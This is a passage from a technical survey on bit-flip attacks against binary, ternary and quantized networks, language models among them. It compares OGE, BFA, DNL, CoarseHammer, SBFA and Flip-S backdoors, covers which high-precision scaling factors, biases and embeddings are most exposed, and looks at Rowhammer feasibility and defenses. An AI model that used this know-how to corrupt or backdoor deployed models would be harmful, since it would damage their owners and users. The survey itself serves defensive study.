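Later attacks did better than BFA on binary networks, but how much better is disputed. In 2024, Kundu and colleagues published OGE (Outlier Gradient-based Evolutionary attack), which they describe as the first systematic attack on binary weights. With 150 to 400 flips, it removed half to two-thirds of a binary classifier's accuracy, and BFA needed two to six times as many flips for similar damage. In 2025, a simpler attack that uses no data reportedly removed 90% of a binary ResNet-18's accuracy with five flips. *RA-BNN* had reported about the same relative loss after 5,000 flips on a network of the same name, so the two results almost certainly come from different kinds of network.

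### Why older searches do poorly

The weights in a binary layer all have the same magnitude, so an attacker has to use gradients to choose which ones to flip. The sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker computes the gradients on a real-valued approximation of the network. Kundu and colleagues argue that this approximation is accurate enough in practice.

The larger difficulty is that flips interact, and an attack on a binary network needs many of them. *No Data, No Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) gives an example from MobileNetV3-Large, an ordinary image classifier. Reversing the signs of its two largest weights removed 81% of its accuracy. Reversing a third weight in the same filter as an earlier one reduced the accuracy loss to 47%, while reversing a weight in a different filter raised it to 94%. BFA can't undo such a mistake, because it never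 revisits earlier choices. An attack with 13 flips has 78 pairs that might interact, and one with 400 has almost 80,000, so bad early choices are more likely to matter in the larger attack.

Older attacks can still work on binary networks. BFA does far better than random flipping on them, and the targeted attacks in *T-BFA* broke a binary ResNet-20 with 16 to 36 flips using the same bit-by-bit search. Kundu and colleagues say that the optimization methods behind some earlier backdoor attacks can't find critical bits in binary networks, because those methods depend on the size of the weights. They didn't test this, and it may not apply to every such method. TA-LBF, for example, treats each stored bit as a variable that is 0 or 1, which fits a one-bit weight without any change.

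### How OGE chooses its flips

OGE narrows millions of weights down to about a thousand candidates, then searches for the best combination among them.

1. In each layer separately, take the k weights with the largest gradients in absolute value, flip them all at once, record the loss and restore them. The layers with the highest losses go on to the next step. The attack compares losses because gradients from different layers aren't on the same scale: the chain rule multiplies a different number of terms for each layer.
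2. Within those layers, keep the weights whose gradients are outliers. OGE finds them with an isolation forest, a method that splits the data at random points until each value stands alone. Unusual values end up alone after few splits. OGE repeats this for many batches of images and ranks the weights by how often they stand out the most.
3. Draw a number of random sets from the candidates, each with as many weights as the attacker plans to flip. Flip each set in full and record the loss.
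4. Keep the sets with the highest losses. Make new ones by pooling the weights of two surviving sets and drawing the planned number at random from the pool. Repeat for about 80 rounds, after which the results hardly improve, and use the best set.

OGE's main advantage over BFA comes from its fourth step, which evaluates whole sets of weights and can drop one that works badly with the others. A binary weight can move in only one direction, and BFA checks for every bit whether that direction raises the loss. As the paper describes OGE, its first two steps use only the absolute size of the gradient, so some candidates may lower the loss when flipped, and the search in the fourth step has to remove them.

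The search covers only a tiny part of the possibilities, since there are more than 10^215 ways to choose 200 weights from 1,000. It also has no mutation, the step in which many evolutionary algorithms introduce random new elements, so a weight that disappears from every surviving set never returns. One of the paper's experiments shows the effect of these limits. With 300 flips on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, OGE removed 55.3% of the accuracy when it chose from 1,000 candidates, 50.6% with 2,000 and 47.3% with 3,000. The longer lists should contain every weight on the shorter ones, so their best possible set can't be worse, but the search didn't find it. The true minimum number of flips is therefore probably lower than OGE's counts.

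### Results on BinaryNet

The main experiments used BinaryNet, a complete binary network with 10.3 million weights, trained on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Kundu and colleagues compared OGE with BFA and with 50,000 random flips.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | 50,000 random flips | BFA | OGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.07% | 91.9% | 45.2% after 500 flips | 42.1% after 200 flips |
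| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 80.05% | 38.1% after 740 flips | 39.5% after 400 flips |
| GTSRB | 98.7% | 98.5% | 42.8% after 950 flips | 31.48% after 150 flips |

OGE used 84% fewer flips than BFA on GTSRB, the paper's headline figure, but only 46% fewer on CIFAR-10, where it also did slightly less damage. Results also vary a little between experiments. The reported relative drop for 200 flips on Fashion-MNIST is 54.3% in one place and 50.9% in another, which is unsurprising because the search starts from random sets.

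All three networks were still well above random guessing at the flip counts in the table, so those counts are not the number of flips needed to make a network fail. With 400 flips, the Fashion-MNIST network had about 33% accuracy. Only the GTSRB network collapsed, to 0.6% after 400 flips, which is below the 2.3% expected from guessing among 43 classes.

Kundu and colleagues conclude that binarization is an insufficient defense against OGE, and their results show that a few hundred flips can do serious damage. But the paper has no 8-bit version of BinaryNet for comparison, so the results don't show how many more flips the attack needed because of binarization. OGE also computed its gradients on the test data, so it may have tuned its flips to some of the same images later used to measure the damage.

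### The first and last layers

On all three datasets, the first convolution and the last dense layer, which produces the class scores, were the most vulnerable. On Fashion-MNIST, flipping the 200 weights with the largest gradients gave a loss of 0.79 in the first layer, 0.67 in the last, and less than 0.5 in every other layer. With 800 flips in the first layer, the loss reached 2.31, about the same as for a network that gives all ten classes equal probability (2.30). BFA also flipped weights in one or two of the middle layers, where each flip raises the loss less.

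Khoshavi, Roohi and Bi (2020), in *Hardware-assisted Black-box Adversarial Attack Evaluation Framework on Binarized Neural Network*, had already found that the first layer was the most vulnerable "by far". They injected single and multiple bit flips into individual layers of networks with one or two bits per weight, running on a programmable chip. Flips in the activations, which defenses based on weight values don't address, were also very damaging. They concluded that using fewer bits makes an accelerator more vulnerable, the opposite of the usual claim, but they compared only 1-bit and 2-bit networks.

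These layers are also small. In the original BinaryNet design for CIFAR-10, the first layer has 128 filters of 3 by 3 pixels over three color channels, or 3,456 weights, and the last has 1,024 weights for each of ten classes, or 10,240. If Kundu and colleagues kept these sizes, the 400 flips in the CIFAR-10 network changed about 3% of the weights in the two layers, a much larger share than 400 out of 10.3 million.

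The layer sizes partly explain why random flips did so little damage. Of 50,000 random flips, only about 66 would land in the two weak layers. But all 50,000 flips, including those 66, lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point, so most weights in the weak layers can't be critical either.

### Larger networks

Kundu and colleagues ran OGE on six networks for ImageNet and plotted the results for up to 400 flips on XNOR-Net and up to 100 on the other five. OGE did more damage than BFA or random flips on every network. QuickNet was the most vulnerable, partly because it uses filters that each process a single channel, the same feature that made one flip so damaging in MobileNet-V2. XNOR-Net was the most resistant, which Kundu and colleagues attribute to the approximations in its convolutions.

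The ImageNet experiments are harder to interpret than those on BinaryNet. The networks' clean accuracies are 58.7% for XNOR-Net and 65.4% for Bi-Real Net. *RA-BNN* lists 51.2% and 56.4% for the ResNet-18 versions of the same designs, so Kundu and colleagues either used different versions or measured accuracy differently. If these networks also kept their first and last layers in higher precision, flips in those layers would not be flips of binary weights.

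The paper's only language model is BinaryBERT, a version of BERT with binary weights. The main test of it was MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After 1,500 bit flips, accuracy fell by 50.8% of its original value. If BinaryBERT started at around 80%, this would leave about 39%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

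The paper gives these 1,500 flips as 0.000018% of the parameters, but that would mean a model with 8.3 billion parameters, and the standard BERT has about 110 million. The number is almost certainly a fraction with a percent sign added by mistake, because 1,500 is 0.000018 of the 84.9 million weights in the weight matrices of the standard BERT's 12 layers, excluding the table that represents words. The correct share is therefore about 0.0018%, a hundred times larger than stated. The same mistake seems to affect the second BinaryBERT result, a drop of over 90% in F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) with flips in "less than 0.000014%" of the parameters. Read as a fraction, this is fewer than about 1,200 flips.

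### A network with binary in its name

The local binary pattern network also uses very little memory, but it isn't a network with binary weights. It compares pixels with their neighbors instead of multiplying them by weights, and it combines the yes-or-no results into multi-bit numbers. Roohi and Angizi (2022), in *Efficient Targeted Bit-Flip Attack Against the Local Binary Pattern Network*, attacked such a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In simulation, flipping only the most significant bit of the first layer lowered its accuracy from 99.51% to 18%. The summary doesn't specify whether this means one stored bit or the top bit of every kernel in the layer, so the number of flips is unclear. Either way, the network has the weakness described earlier for 8-bit weights, because combining single bits into larger numbers creates top bits again.

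### Five flips on a binary ResNet-18

The five-flip result comes from the DNL attack, which reverses the signs of large weights in the early layers. Galil and colleagues measure damage as the share of the original accuracy that the network loses. The table shows their results for the binary and floating-point versions of ResNet-18.

| Flips | Binary ResNet-18 | Ordinary ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14% | 10.3% |
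| 2 | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 60.7% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 90.4% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 96.5% | 70.6% |

From the third flip on, the binary network was the easier one to break. This would be remarkable if the flipped weights were binary, because all earlier measurements found that binary networks need more flips than ordinary ones, although they disagree about how many more.

Different definitions of failure can't explain the gap. Measured the same way, the complete binary ResNet-18 that *RA-BNN* attacked on ImageNet lost 91.7% of its accuracy after 5,000 flips, and DNL did almost as much damage with five. The dataset probably doesn't explain it either. Galil and colleagues don't name theirs, but a loss of 96.5% suggests one with many classes, such as ImageNet or CIFAR-100. It is unlikely to be CIFAR-10, where a ruined network still gets about 10% of the images right by chance and so rarely loses more than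 about 89% of its accuracy.

The location of the flips could matter more. DNL flips weights near the input, where BFA may have missed weak points because of the binary activations. However, BFA tests a candidate from every layer at each step, so if a few flips in the early layers could ruin the network, BFA must have used the gradients to choose the wrong weight in those layers thousands of times.

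DNL also has less information than BFA. It ranks weights by size, and the weights in a complete binary layer are all the same size, so it would choose more or less arbitrarily. It could choose better if the software still held the latent weights from training, which differ in size, but flipping one would still only reverse a binary weight. The first layer of a ResNet-18 for ImageNet has 64 filters with 147 weights each. Reversing a weight changes it by twice its absolute value, so reversing one of 147 equal weights changes a filter by 2/147, or 1.4%, of the sum of its weights' absolute values. In a floating-point filter where the largest weight makes up a tenth of that sum, reversing it changes the filter by 20%. Three changes of 1.4% are unlikely to remove 60% of a network's accuracy.

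The most plausible explanation is therefore the one suggested earlier, that DNL hit high-precision weights. A footnote says the network follows the "RA-BNN recipe", but there are two such recipes, one that makes every layer binary and one that keeps the first and last layers in higher precision. Both use the training method of an earlier binary network that also kept those layers in higher precision. Galil and colleagues don't say which recipe they followed or which weights their attack flipped.

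The first flip doesn't fit this explanation neatly. It lowered accuracy by only 0.14%, compared with 10.3% on the ordinary ResNet-18, although flipping a large high-precision weight near the input should have done at least as much damage. The flipped weight may have belonged to an unimportant filter. Listing the flipped weights, or repeating the attack on a ResNet-18 with every layer binary, would settle the question.

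### Reconciling the other counts

The remaining counts for binary networks differ by a factor of more than 50, but the networks and stopping points differ too.

| Network | Attack | Flips | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, binary weights only | BFA | 89 or 541 | about 11% |
| ResNet-20, binary weights only | all-to-one | 35.5 | about 10% |
| ResNet-20, complete binary | BFA | 1,080 | 10% |
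| ResNet-20, complete binary | all-to-one | 529 | 11% |
| VGG, complete binary | BFA | 1,969 or 2,149 | 11% |
| BinaryNet, complete binary | BFA | 740 | 38% |
| BinaryNet, complete binary | OGE | 400 | 39.5% |

All of these results are for CIFAR-10. BinaryNet has a similar design to the VGG network, so 38% accuracy after 740 flips and 11% after about 2,000 could be two points on the same decline. The results from Kundu and colleagues and *RA-BNN* are therefore more consistent than their conclusions suggest. If OGE saved the same share of flips down to random guessing as it did at 39.5% accuracy, it would still need more than 1,000 flips on the VGG network.

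On these figures, a search designed for binary weights roughly halves the number of flips needed on CIFAR-10. Changing the attack's goal can reduce it more. Pushing every image into one class took half as many flips as BFA on the complete binary ResNet-20, and between 2.5 and 15 times fewer on the version with ordinary activations, depending on which BFA count is right. OGE maximizes the ordinary loss, as BFA does, and nobody seems to have combined its search over whole sets with an all-to-one goal. Combining them might take fewer flips than either method alone.

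### The defenders' best reply

Memory layout is an even bigger obstacle for OGE than for BFA, because OGE puts all its flips into two small layers. With the layer sizes given earlier, their 13,696 weights take up 1,712 bytes, less than half a memory page. The CIFAR-10 attack would need 400 exact bits on one or two pages. The memory that Tol and colleagues profiled had about 12 weak cells per page, so Rowhammer couldn't make those flips. GTSRB has 43 classes, which makes the last layer larger, but the two layers would still fill only about one and a half pages, far too few for 150 chosen flips. Kundu and colleagues simulated their flips and didn't try them on real memory.

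A network is also easier to guard when the damaging flips are concentrated. Galil and colleagues tested this on 8-bit networks by protecting the weights that DNL ranks highest and then allowing BFA ten flips. Protecting 100 weights of a ResNet-18 reduced the loss of accuracy from 88.9% to 58.8%, and protecting 100,000, about 1% of the total, reduced it to zero. MobileNet-V2 still lost 44.3% with 1% of its weights protected. In a complete binary network, a defender couldn't rank the weights by size and would have to rank whole layers by trial flips, as OGE does. Guarding the first and last layers of BinaryNet would cover only about 0.13% of its weights. The attacker would then move to the middle layers, as the attacks on VGG-16 did when Yao and colleagues barred them from flipping the most dangerous bits. Flips in BinaryNet's middle layers do less damage, though.

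The defense that Kundu and colleagues propose hides which weights to flip but doesn't stop an attacker from flipping them. It would encrypt the most vulnerable weights by XORing each one with a secret key bit, which reverses the weight if the key bit is 1 and leaves it unchanged if it is 0. An attacker who copies the network without the key gets one with very low accuracy and can't use it to search for critical weights. But flipping an encrypted bit in memory still reverses the weight after decryption, whatever the key is. Hiding the critical weights may not help much either, because the paper's threat model assumes that many victims start from public models, whose weak points an attacker can study in advance. The paper also estimates that the extra circuits would nearly double the hardware needed for processing, which removes much of the reason for using a binary network.

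The memory-layout argument also has limits. The 84.9 million weights of BinaryBERT would fill about 2,600 pages at one bit each, so the 1,500 flips in that experiment average less than one per page. If they are spread evenly, an attacker could meet even the strict rule of one flip per page, but the paper doesn't report where they landed. Attackers can also change memory without Rowhammer. Galil and colleagues list other methods, including malicious firmware, software with control of the operating system, and devices that can write to memory directly. An attacker with that kind of access can choose any bits, so a network that needs 400 flips is hardly safer than one that needs 13.

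## Which values in binary and ternary models stay in high precision, and can they be attacked?

A model with binary or ternary weights still stores some numbers in 8, 16 or 32 bits, and a flip can change these far more than it can change a binary weight. In 8-bit models, the numbers kept in higher precision are the easiest target. Abumandour and colleagues broke ten models by flipping random bits in these numbers, without knowing any of the weights. Nobody appears to have tried this on a binary or ternary model. It would probably work on one with ordinary activations, but this is less certain for a complete binary network, whose activations are also binary.

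### What stays in 8, 16 or 32 bits

The list varies from model to model, but these are the usual items.

- Scaling factors, one for each layer, channel or block of weights.
- Normalization parameters. Batch normalization stores four numbers per channel (a mean, a variance, and a learned scale and shift). Language models mostly use a simpler kind with one learned scale per channel.
- Biases, the constants that a network adds to each neuron's sum.
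- The whole first and last layers, in many binary image classifiers.
- Token embeddings in language models. This is a table with one long vector of numbers for each word or word fragment (token) in the vocabulary.

These numbers take up little of an 8-bit model, but their share grows when the other weights use fewer bits. ResNet-18 has 4,800 channels, so its batch normalization stores 19,200 numbers, and its last layer has 1,000 biases. At 32 bits each, they take up about 650,000 bits. The table shows, for four versions of the network, how much lies outside the 8-bit or binary weights.

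| Version of ResNet-18 | Bits in the low-precision weights | Bits in everything else | Share of everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 93.4 million | 0.65 million | 0.7% |
| Binary weights in every layer | 11.7 million | 0.65 million | 5% |
| Binary, first and last layers in 8 bits | 11.2 million | 4.8 million | 30% |
| Binary, first and last layers in 32 bits | 11.2 million | 17.3 million | 61% |

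In the last version, a random bit flip is more likely to hit a floating-point number than a binary weight. Some software merges batch normalization into a single bias per channel, which lowers the 5% in the second row to about 1.6%.

### One scaling factor for a whole channel

Changing a scaling factor changes every weight that shares it by the same proportion. Suppose the factor is 0.05, stored as a 32-bit floating-point number. Flipping its sign bit or one of its eight exponent bits has the following results.

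| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | -0.05 |
| Exponent, highest bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| Exponent, 2nd | about 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Exponent, 3rd | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| Exponent, 4th | 0.0000008 |
| Exponent, 5th | 0.0002 |
| Exponent, 6th | 0.8 |
| Exponent, 7th | 0.0125 |
| Exponent, lowest bit | 0.1 |

Flipping the sign bit of a scaling factor has the same effect as flipping every binary weight that uses the factor. In the largest layers of ResNet-18, that is 4,608 weights if each channel has its own factor and about 2.4 million if the layer shares one. Flipping any one of four exponent bits shrinks the factor almost to zero, which removes the channel or the layer from the network. Flipping one of the 23 mantissa bits changes the factor by at most 31%.

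Later steps can undo some of the effect of a changed scaling factor. Many language models rescale each layer's output based on its size at run time, which partly cancels a change that makes the whole output larger or smaller, but not a reversed sign or a change to a single channel. Batch normalization doesn't cancel any of these changes because it uses averages stored during training. In a fully binary network, where layers pass on only signs, the size of the factor matters only if the network adds a bias or compares the sum with a stored threshold.

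*Your Scale Factors are My Weapon* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) describes Flip-S, an attack that plants backdoors in quantized vision transformers, which are image classifiers built like language models. Flip-S finds the most important bits in a model's scaling factors and flips them. With 50 flips, it reached success rates above 90% on five designs at two levels of quantization, and it needed 8 to 20 times fewer flips than the best earlier attack. It also keeps its flips at least 4 kilobytes apart to meet Rowhammer's limit of one flip per memory page. Earlier attacks on these models put their flips too close together.

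Flip-S works because many weights share one factor, as they do in binary networks. But it is a targeted attack on networks with multi-bit weights and ordinary activations, so its flip counts may not carry over to binary networks.

### Breaking a model without knowing its weights

CoarseHammer, the attack by Abumandour and colleagues, picks its targets by size and bit width alone. In convolutional networks, the targets are the 32-bit biases. In language models, they are the normalization parameters and the biases of the attention layers. The attacker needs to know the network's architecture, but doesn't need its weights or any data. Any flipped bit within the targets helps the attack.

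The group tested the idea on six convolutional networks (five for images and one for spoken commands) and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. It flipped random bits one after another until accuracy was no better than always giving the most common answer. One set of runs flipped bits anywhere in the model, and the other flipped only bits in the high-precision numbers.

| Models | Random flips anywhere | Random flips in high-precision numbers |
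|---|---|---|
| Six convolutional networks | After 64 flips, median accuracy almost unchanged on five of them | Reached chance within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs |
| Four language models | Reached chance within 64 flips in at most 12.5% of runs | Reached chance within 64 flips in at least 81.5% of runs |

The median successful attack took 14 flips on the most resistant convolutional network, ResNet-50, and 24 on the most resistant language model. On ResNet-18, one random flip in a high-precision number lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with zero for a flip in an 8-bit weight.

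The speech network is the exception in the first column, as random flips anywhere in it reduced its accuracy to chance in 33.4% of runs. It keeps 9.7% of its bits in 32-bit numbers, a larger share than any of the other five. The all-binary ResNet-18 in the first table keeps 5%, which is closer to the speech network's share than to that of its own 8-bit version. Binary weights do well in tests with random errors partly because those tests often put errors only in the weights.

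The biases are fragile because they are stored in the same units as the totals they are added to. The software multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations and adds the products and the bias in a 32-bit total, so flipping bit k of the bias changes the total by 2^k. A neuron in the last stage of ResNet-18 has 4,608 inputs, and its total can't exceed about 74 million, which is less than 2^27. Flipping any of the top five bits of the bias shifts the total by more than all the inputs together could. Typical totals are much smaller than the maximum, so flipping many of the lower bits is harmful too. A harmful flip makes the channel give its largest or smallest possible output for every image.

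Accepting any bit also makes the attack much easier on real memory. Suppose the attacker has searched m memory pages for weak cells, each cell is weak with probability p, and the model has L target bits spread over C pages. The chance that at least one target bit can be placed on a weak cell is

1 - (1 - p)^(mL/C).

In one gigabyte (262,144 pages) with 0.01 weak cells per million, the chance is about 93% if each target page has 1,000 acceptable bits, compared with the 0.26% given earlier for one exact bit.

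On a real desktop with a built-in Rowhammer defense, the attack reduced the median accuracy of all four language models on MMLU, a four-option exam in 57 subjects, to the 25% expected from guessing. ResNet-50 was the most resistant, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 21.6%. The attackers did not need access to the model file. They hammered 16 prepared memory pages, which flipped about 65 bits in the target numbers of each language model and 3 to 12 in those of each convolutional network.

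### Does this carry over to binary weights?

Abumandour and colleagues also attacked models with weights reduced to 6 and 4 bits. The attack succeeded in 94.6% to 98.7% of runs on two ResNets and in 96% of runs on Llama-3.2-3B, with little difference between the two bit widths. They argue that a model with binary weights would still have these high-precision targets, because binarizing them as well would reduce accuracy too much. They did not test a binary or ternary model.

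Judging from the arithmetic, biases seem to become more dangerous in a network with binary weights and 8-bit activations. The largest possible total for the neuron described above falls from 74 million to about 585,000, because each weight is now plus or minus one. If the software still stores the bias as a 32-bit integer, any one of 12 bits, rather than five, can outweigh all the inputs together.

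Complete binary networks should be less vulnerable. A corrupted bias can still lock a neuron's output at one value, but that value is +1 or -1, the same size as its normal output. If a channel is stuck at one value and each neuron in the next layer has 4,608 random inputs, about 2% of that layer's outputs change sign, so an attacker would have to disable many channels to do much damage.

The protection ends at the last layer, which in *RA-BNN*'s design receives floating-point numbers. If the attacker flips the highest exponent bit of a normalization parameter just before that layer, one feature can become so large that the others no longer affect the class scores, and the network would choose the same class for nearly every image. One flip would then be enough to break a kind of network that needed 529 or 1,080 flips in its binary weights to fail. This is a prediction from the arithmetic,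 and it assumes that the software doesn't limit feature sizes.

### One flip in a language model

An attacker who knows the weights can break an ordinary language model with a single bit flip. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) scores each weight by multiplying the absolute gradient of the loss by the largest change that one flip can make to the weight. It counts only flips that keep the weight within the range of values already in its layer, which avoids crashes and defeats a defense that looks for weights of unusual size. The attack then tries the 100 flips with the highest scores. On a model with 14 billion parameters, the search took about 18 minutes on one GPU.

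Guo and colleagues attacked seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on two tests each. With the weights in a 16-bit floating-point format, flipping one bit brought accuracy below chance in all 14 cases, usually to zero. A score of zero on a multiple-choice exam means the model no longer gives a valid answer. Each result is the best of three attempts, and accuracy was measured on only 100 questions.

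They also attacked the models with 8-bit weights. When they could flip only bits of those weights, one flip was enough in 11 of the 14 cases. When they could also flip the normalization parameters and biases, which stay in floating point, one flip was enough in all 14. The difference was clearest on Gemma3-12B, where the two tests required five and seven flips of 8-bit weights, but only one flip each when the attack included floating-point values.

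A ternary language model also keeps its normalization parameters in floating point, so it probably has similar weak points. The 11 successes on 8-bit weights are less informative, because a flip can't change a ternary weight as much. But even a small change can do damage if the weight multiplies a large activation, and ternary weights don't limit activations. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) traced severe failures of OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, to single flips in weights that multiply one particular activation channel. That channel reached a magnitude of about 6, while its neighbors mostly stayed within 0.2. The error from a flip is the change in the weight times the activation, so the same flip causes an error about 30 times larger in that channel.

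### A ternary language model in numbers

BitNet b1.58 2B4T is a ternary language model from Microsoft Research with two billion parameters. The matrices in its transformer layers hold only -1, 0 and +1, while its activations have 8 bits (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*). The model has no biases, which are one of CoarseHammer's targets, but it has normalization layers, scaling factors and an embedding table.

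Everything except the embeddings takes 0.4 gigabytes, about what two billion weights need at 1.58 bits each (the theoretical minimum for three values). The embedding table has 128,256 rows, one per token. Its size also depends on row length and number format, so the table below gives its share of the model's bits for some plausible values.

| Numbers per token | 8-bit embeddings | 16-bit embeddings |
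|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 40% | 57% |
| 2,560 | 45% | 62% |
| 3,072 | 50% | 66% |

The embeddings store 2,560 16-bit numbers per token and take up 0.66 gigabytes, more than all the ternary weights together. The parameters of a hundred normalization layers of the same width would make up only about 0.1% of the bits.

A bit flip in one row of the embedding table changes the input only for text that contains that row's token. But many small language models also use this table to score the possible next tokens. If the highest exponent bit of a small number in the table flips, the number grows by a factor of at least 65,536, and its token's score can exceed all others. The model would then write that token repeatedly whenever the corresponding activation has the right sign. One in 16 embedding bits is a highest exponent bit, so if this model shares its table in this way, about one in 26 random flips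 across the entire model would hit such a bit.

There is little good evidence on flips in embeddings. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, flipped bits in different parts of language-model files. Average accuracy was 38.1% after flips in the embeddings, 24.3% in the output layer and 18.3% in the feed-forward layers. They describe the flips as single bits but also as units of 500, so it's hard to know how much damage one flip did. Liu and Chen cite an earlier backdoor attack on word embeddings and treat embeddings, scaling factors and normalization as separate targets that their defense doesn't cover.

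Ma and colleagues also published the model's latent weights in a 16-bit format for further training. An attacker can use them to compute gradients and look for weak points before accessing a victim's machine.

### Several weights in one code

Flipping one bit of a ternary weight stored in two bits changes the weight by at most twice the scaling factor. In formats that encode several weights together, one flip can change more than one weight. One format in *Bitnet.cpp*, by Wang and colleagues, stores two weights in four bits. If the software numbers the nine combinations from 0 to 8, counting up in base 3 from -1 and -1, then 10 of the 36 possible flips lead to one of the seven unused codes, and 18 of the other 26 change both weights. Flipping the highest bit of code 0, for example, turns both weights from -1 to +1.

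The five-bit format described earlier keeps one sign bit for each group of three weights, so a fifth of its bits are group signs. In the earlier bell-curve layer, one flip moves a ternary weight by at most 2.3s and an 8-bit weight by at most 4.0s. If all three weights in a group are non-zero, flipping the group's sign bit moves each of them by 2.3s. With independent inputs of similar size, the combined effect is like moving a single weight by 2.3s times the square root of 3, or about 3.9s. In these groups, about one in four, the format loses nearly all the protection that ternary weights offer against a single flip.

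The formats also differ in how many weights share a scaling factor. Bitnet.cpp includes a format with one factor for a whole matrix. The program llama.cpp has a ternary format that takes 2.06 bits per weight, and the extra 0.06 bits match one 16-bit factor for every 256 weights. Flipping a bit in one of these factors affects only 256 weights, but a model with two billion weights has almost eight million of them. The number of bit flips needed to damage a model may therefore differ between formats, even if the model and its outputs are identical.

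### What has been tested on ternary models

There seems to be no published bit-flip attack on a ternary language model, or on any network that its designers call ternary. The closest is the attack in *T-BFA* on a 2-bit ResNet-20 that was probably ternary in practice.

The other tests used random errors. *Low Power In-Memory Implementation of Ternary Neural Networks with Resistive RAM-Based Synapse* (2020) compares ternary and binary networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 when some stored bits are wrong. It tests two types of error, presumably those that reverse a weight's sign and those that confuse zero with a non-zero value. The second type is more common in ternary networks, but it reduced accuracy only at error rates ten times higher. The survey *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (2022) describes a ternary network for handwritten digits, built in special hardware, whose accuracy fell only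 from 97.35% to 94% when 10% of the calculation bits were wrong, while a binary design fell below 80%.

These results are consistent with the arithmetic for ternary weights, but they are weak evidence about resistance to attacks, because 8-bit weights also withstand random flips far better than flips chosen by an attacker.

### Protecting only the high-precision numbers

Since the high-precision numbers are so exposed, an owner might protect them and not the binary weights. In an all-binary ResNet-18, the high-precision numbers take up only 81 kilobytes. An error-correcting code that adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits would need another 10 kilobytes. A chip could also keep this much data in its own memory, out of reach of Rowhammer, though Abumandour and colleagues note that on-chip memory can still be attacked in other ways, such as with a laser.

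In a ternary language model with 16-bit embeddings, the same code would add about 82 megabytes, a fifth of the size of the ternary weights. Storing the embeddings in 8 bits would halve this overhead and remove the exponent bits.

Many existing defenses guard only the weights. Weight reconstruction, for example, leaves out biases and batch-normalization parameters on the assumption that they are too small for Rowhammer to hit precisely, but an attacker who will accept a flip in any bit doesn't need precision. Detecting the damage isn't enough either. Abumandour and colleagues tested a defense that checks each answer against a smaller second model and reruns the main model if they disagree. After the attack, it flagged more than 96% of inputs, but the rerun used the same corrupted values and gave the same wrong answers.

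If the high-precision numbers were fully protected, an attacker would have to attack the weights instead. For a binary ResNet-20 with ordinary activations, the targeted attacks described earlier needed at most 36 flips, which *T-BFA* describes as practical on real memory. Protecting the most vulnerable weights as well may not help much in a language model. When Guo and colleagues excluded the most vulnerable matrix of Llama 3.1 8B from their search, they still found 18 other single flips that each reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero, most of them in the corresponding matrix of the previous layer. Those weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers, and it is unknown whether any single flip in a ternary matrix could do the same.

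## How much accuracy do binary and ternary weights cost in large models?

Making every layer of the image classifier ResNet-18 binary lowers its accuracy by 4 to 18 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Ternary weights reduce accuracy much less in language models, and one ternary model with two billion parameters scores about as well as full-precision models of similar size. But ternary language models keep 8-bit activations, so they avoid the part of the defense that reduces accuracy most and lose the protection it adds. They also need ternary weights from the start of training, so switching is expensive for anyone who already has a finished model.

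### The cost on harder benchmarks

The 2021 version of *RA-BNN* gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on three benchmarks. The last column compares the widened network's weight bits with those of the ordinary complete binary network.

| Dataset | Full precision | Complete binary | Loss | Widened (RA-BNN) | Growth in weight bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 90.14% | 4.1 points | 92.9% | 2.1 times |
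| CIFAR-100 | 76.2% | 66.14% | 10.1 points | 72.29% | 3.5 times |
| ImageNet | 69.7% | 51.9% | 17.8 points | 60.9% | 6.2 times |

The complete binary network loses more than four times as many accuracy points on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, but its errors increase by a similar factor on all three benchmarks. It makes 1.7 times as many errors as the full-precision network on CIFAR-10, 1.4 times as many on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 times as many on ImageNet. It loses more points on harder benchmarks mostly because the full-precision network already makes more errors on them.

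In tests by Bai and colleagues, clustered weights also reduced accuracy more on the harder task, by about 6 points on ImageNet and 1 on CIFAR-10.

### Weights, activations, and the first and last layers

A complete binary network combines three restrictions, and they don't cost the same. The 2025 version of *RA-BNN* separates binary weights from binary activations on CIFAR-10. (Its complete binary ResNet-18 is about a point more accurate than the 2021 one.)

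| Network | 8-bit | Binary weights | Binary weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.7% | 89.01% | 82.33% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.74% | 93.70% | 91.10% |
| VGG | 93.47% | 92.30% | 88.75% |

Binary activations reduce accuracy more than binary weights on all three networks, and they account for almost all of the loss on ResNet-18. A VGG network with 4-bit weights and activations scored 90.76%, lower than the VGG network with binary weights and ordinary activations. A likely reason is that a weight's rounding error stays fixed, so training can adjust the other weights to make up for it, while an activation's rounding error changes with every image.

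Binary activations greatly reduce accuracy, but they also add much of the defense's robustness, most of all on the VGG network.

The first and last layers matter most on ImageNet. RBNN, the binary design that RA-BNN builds on, has a published accuracy of 59.9% with those two layers in higher precision. RA-BNN reports 51.9% for a version it trained with every layer binary. The two layers hold only about 4.5% of ResNet-18's weights, but making them binary accounts for 8 of the 17.8 points lost. Some of that gap could come from differences in training, since RA-BNN trained only the fully binary version. In the widened network, the same change lowers accuracy by 2 points, from 62.9% to 60.9%.

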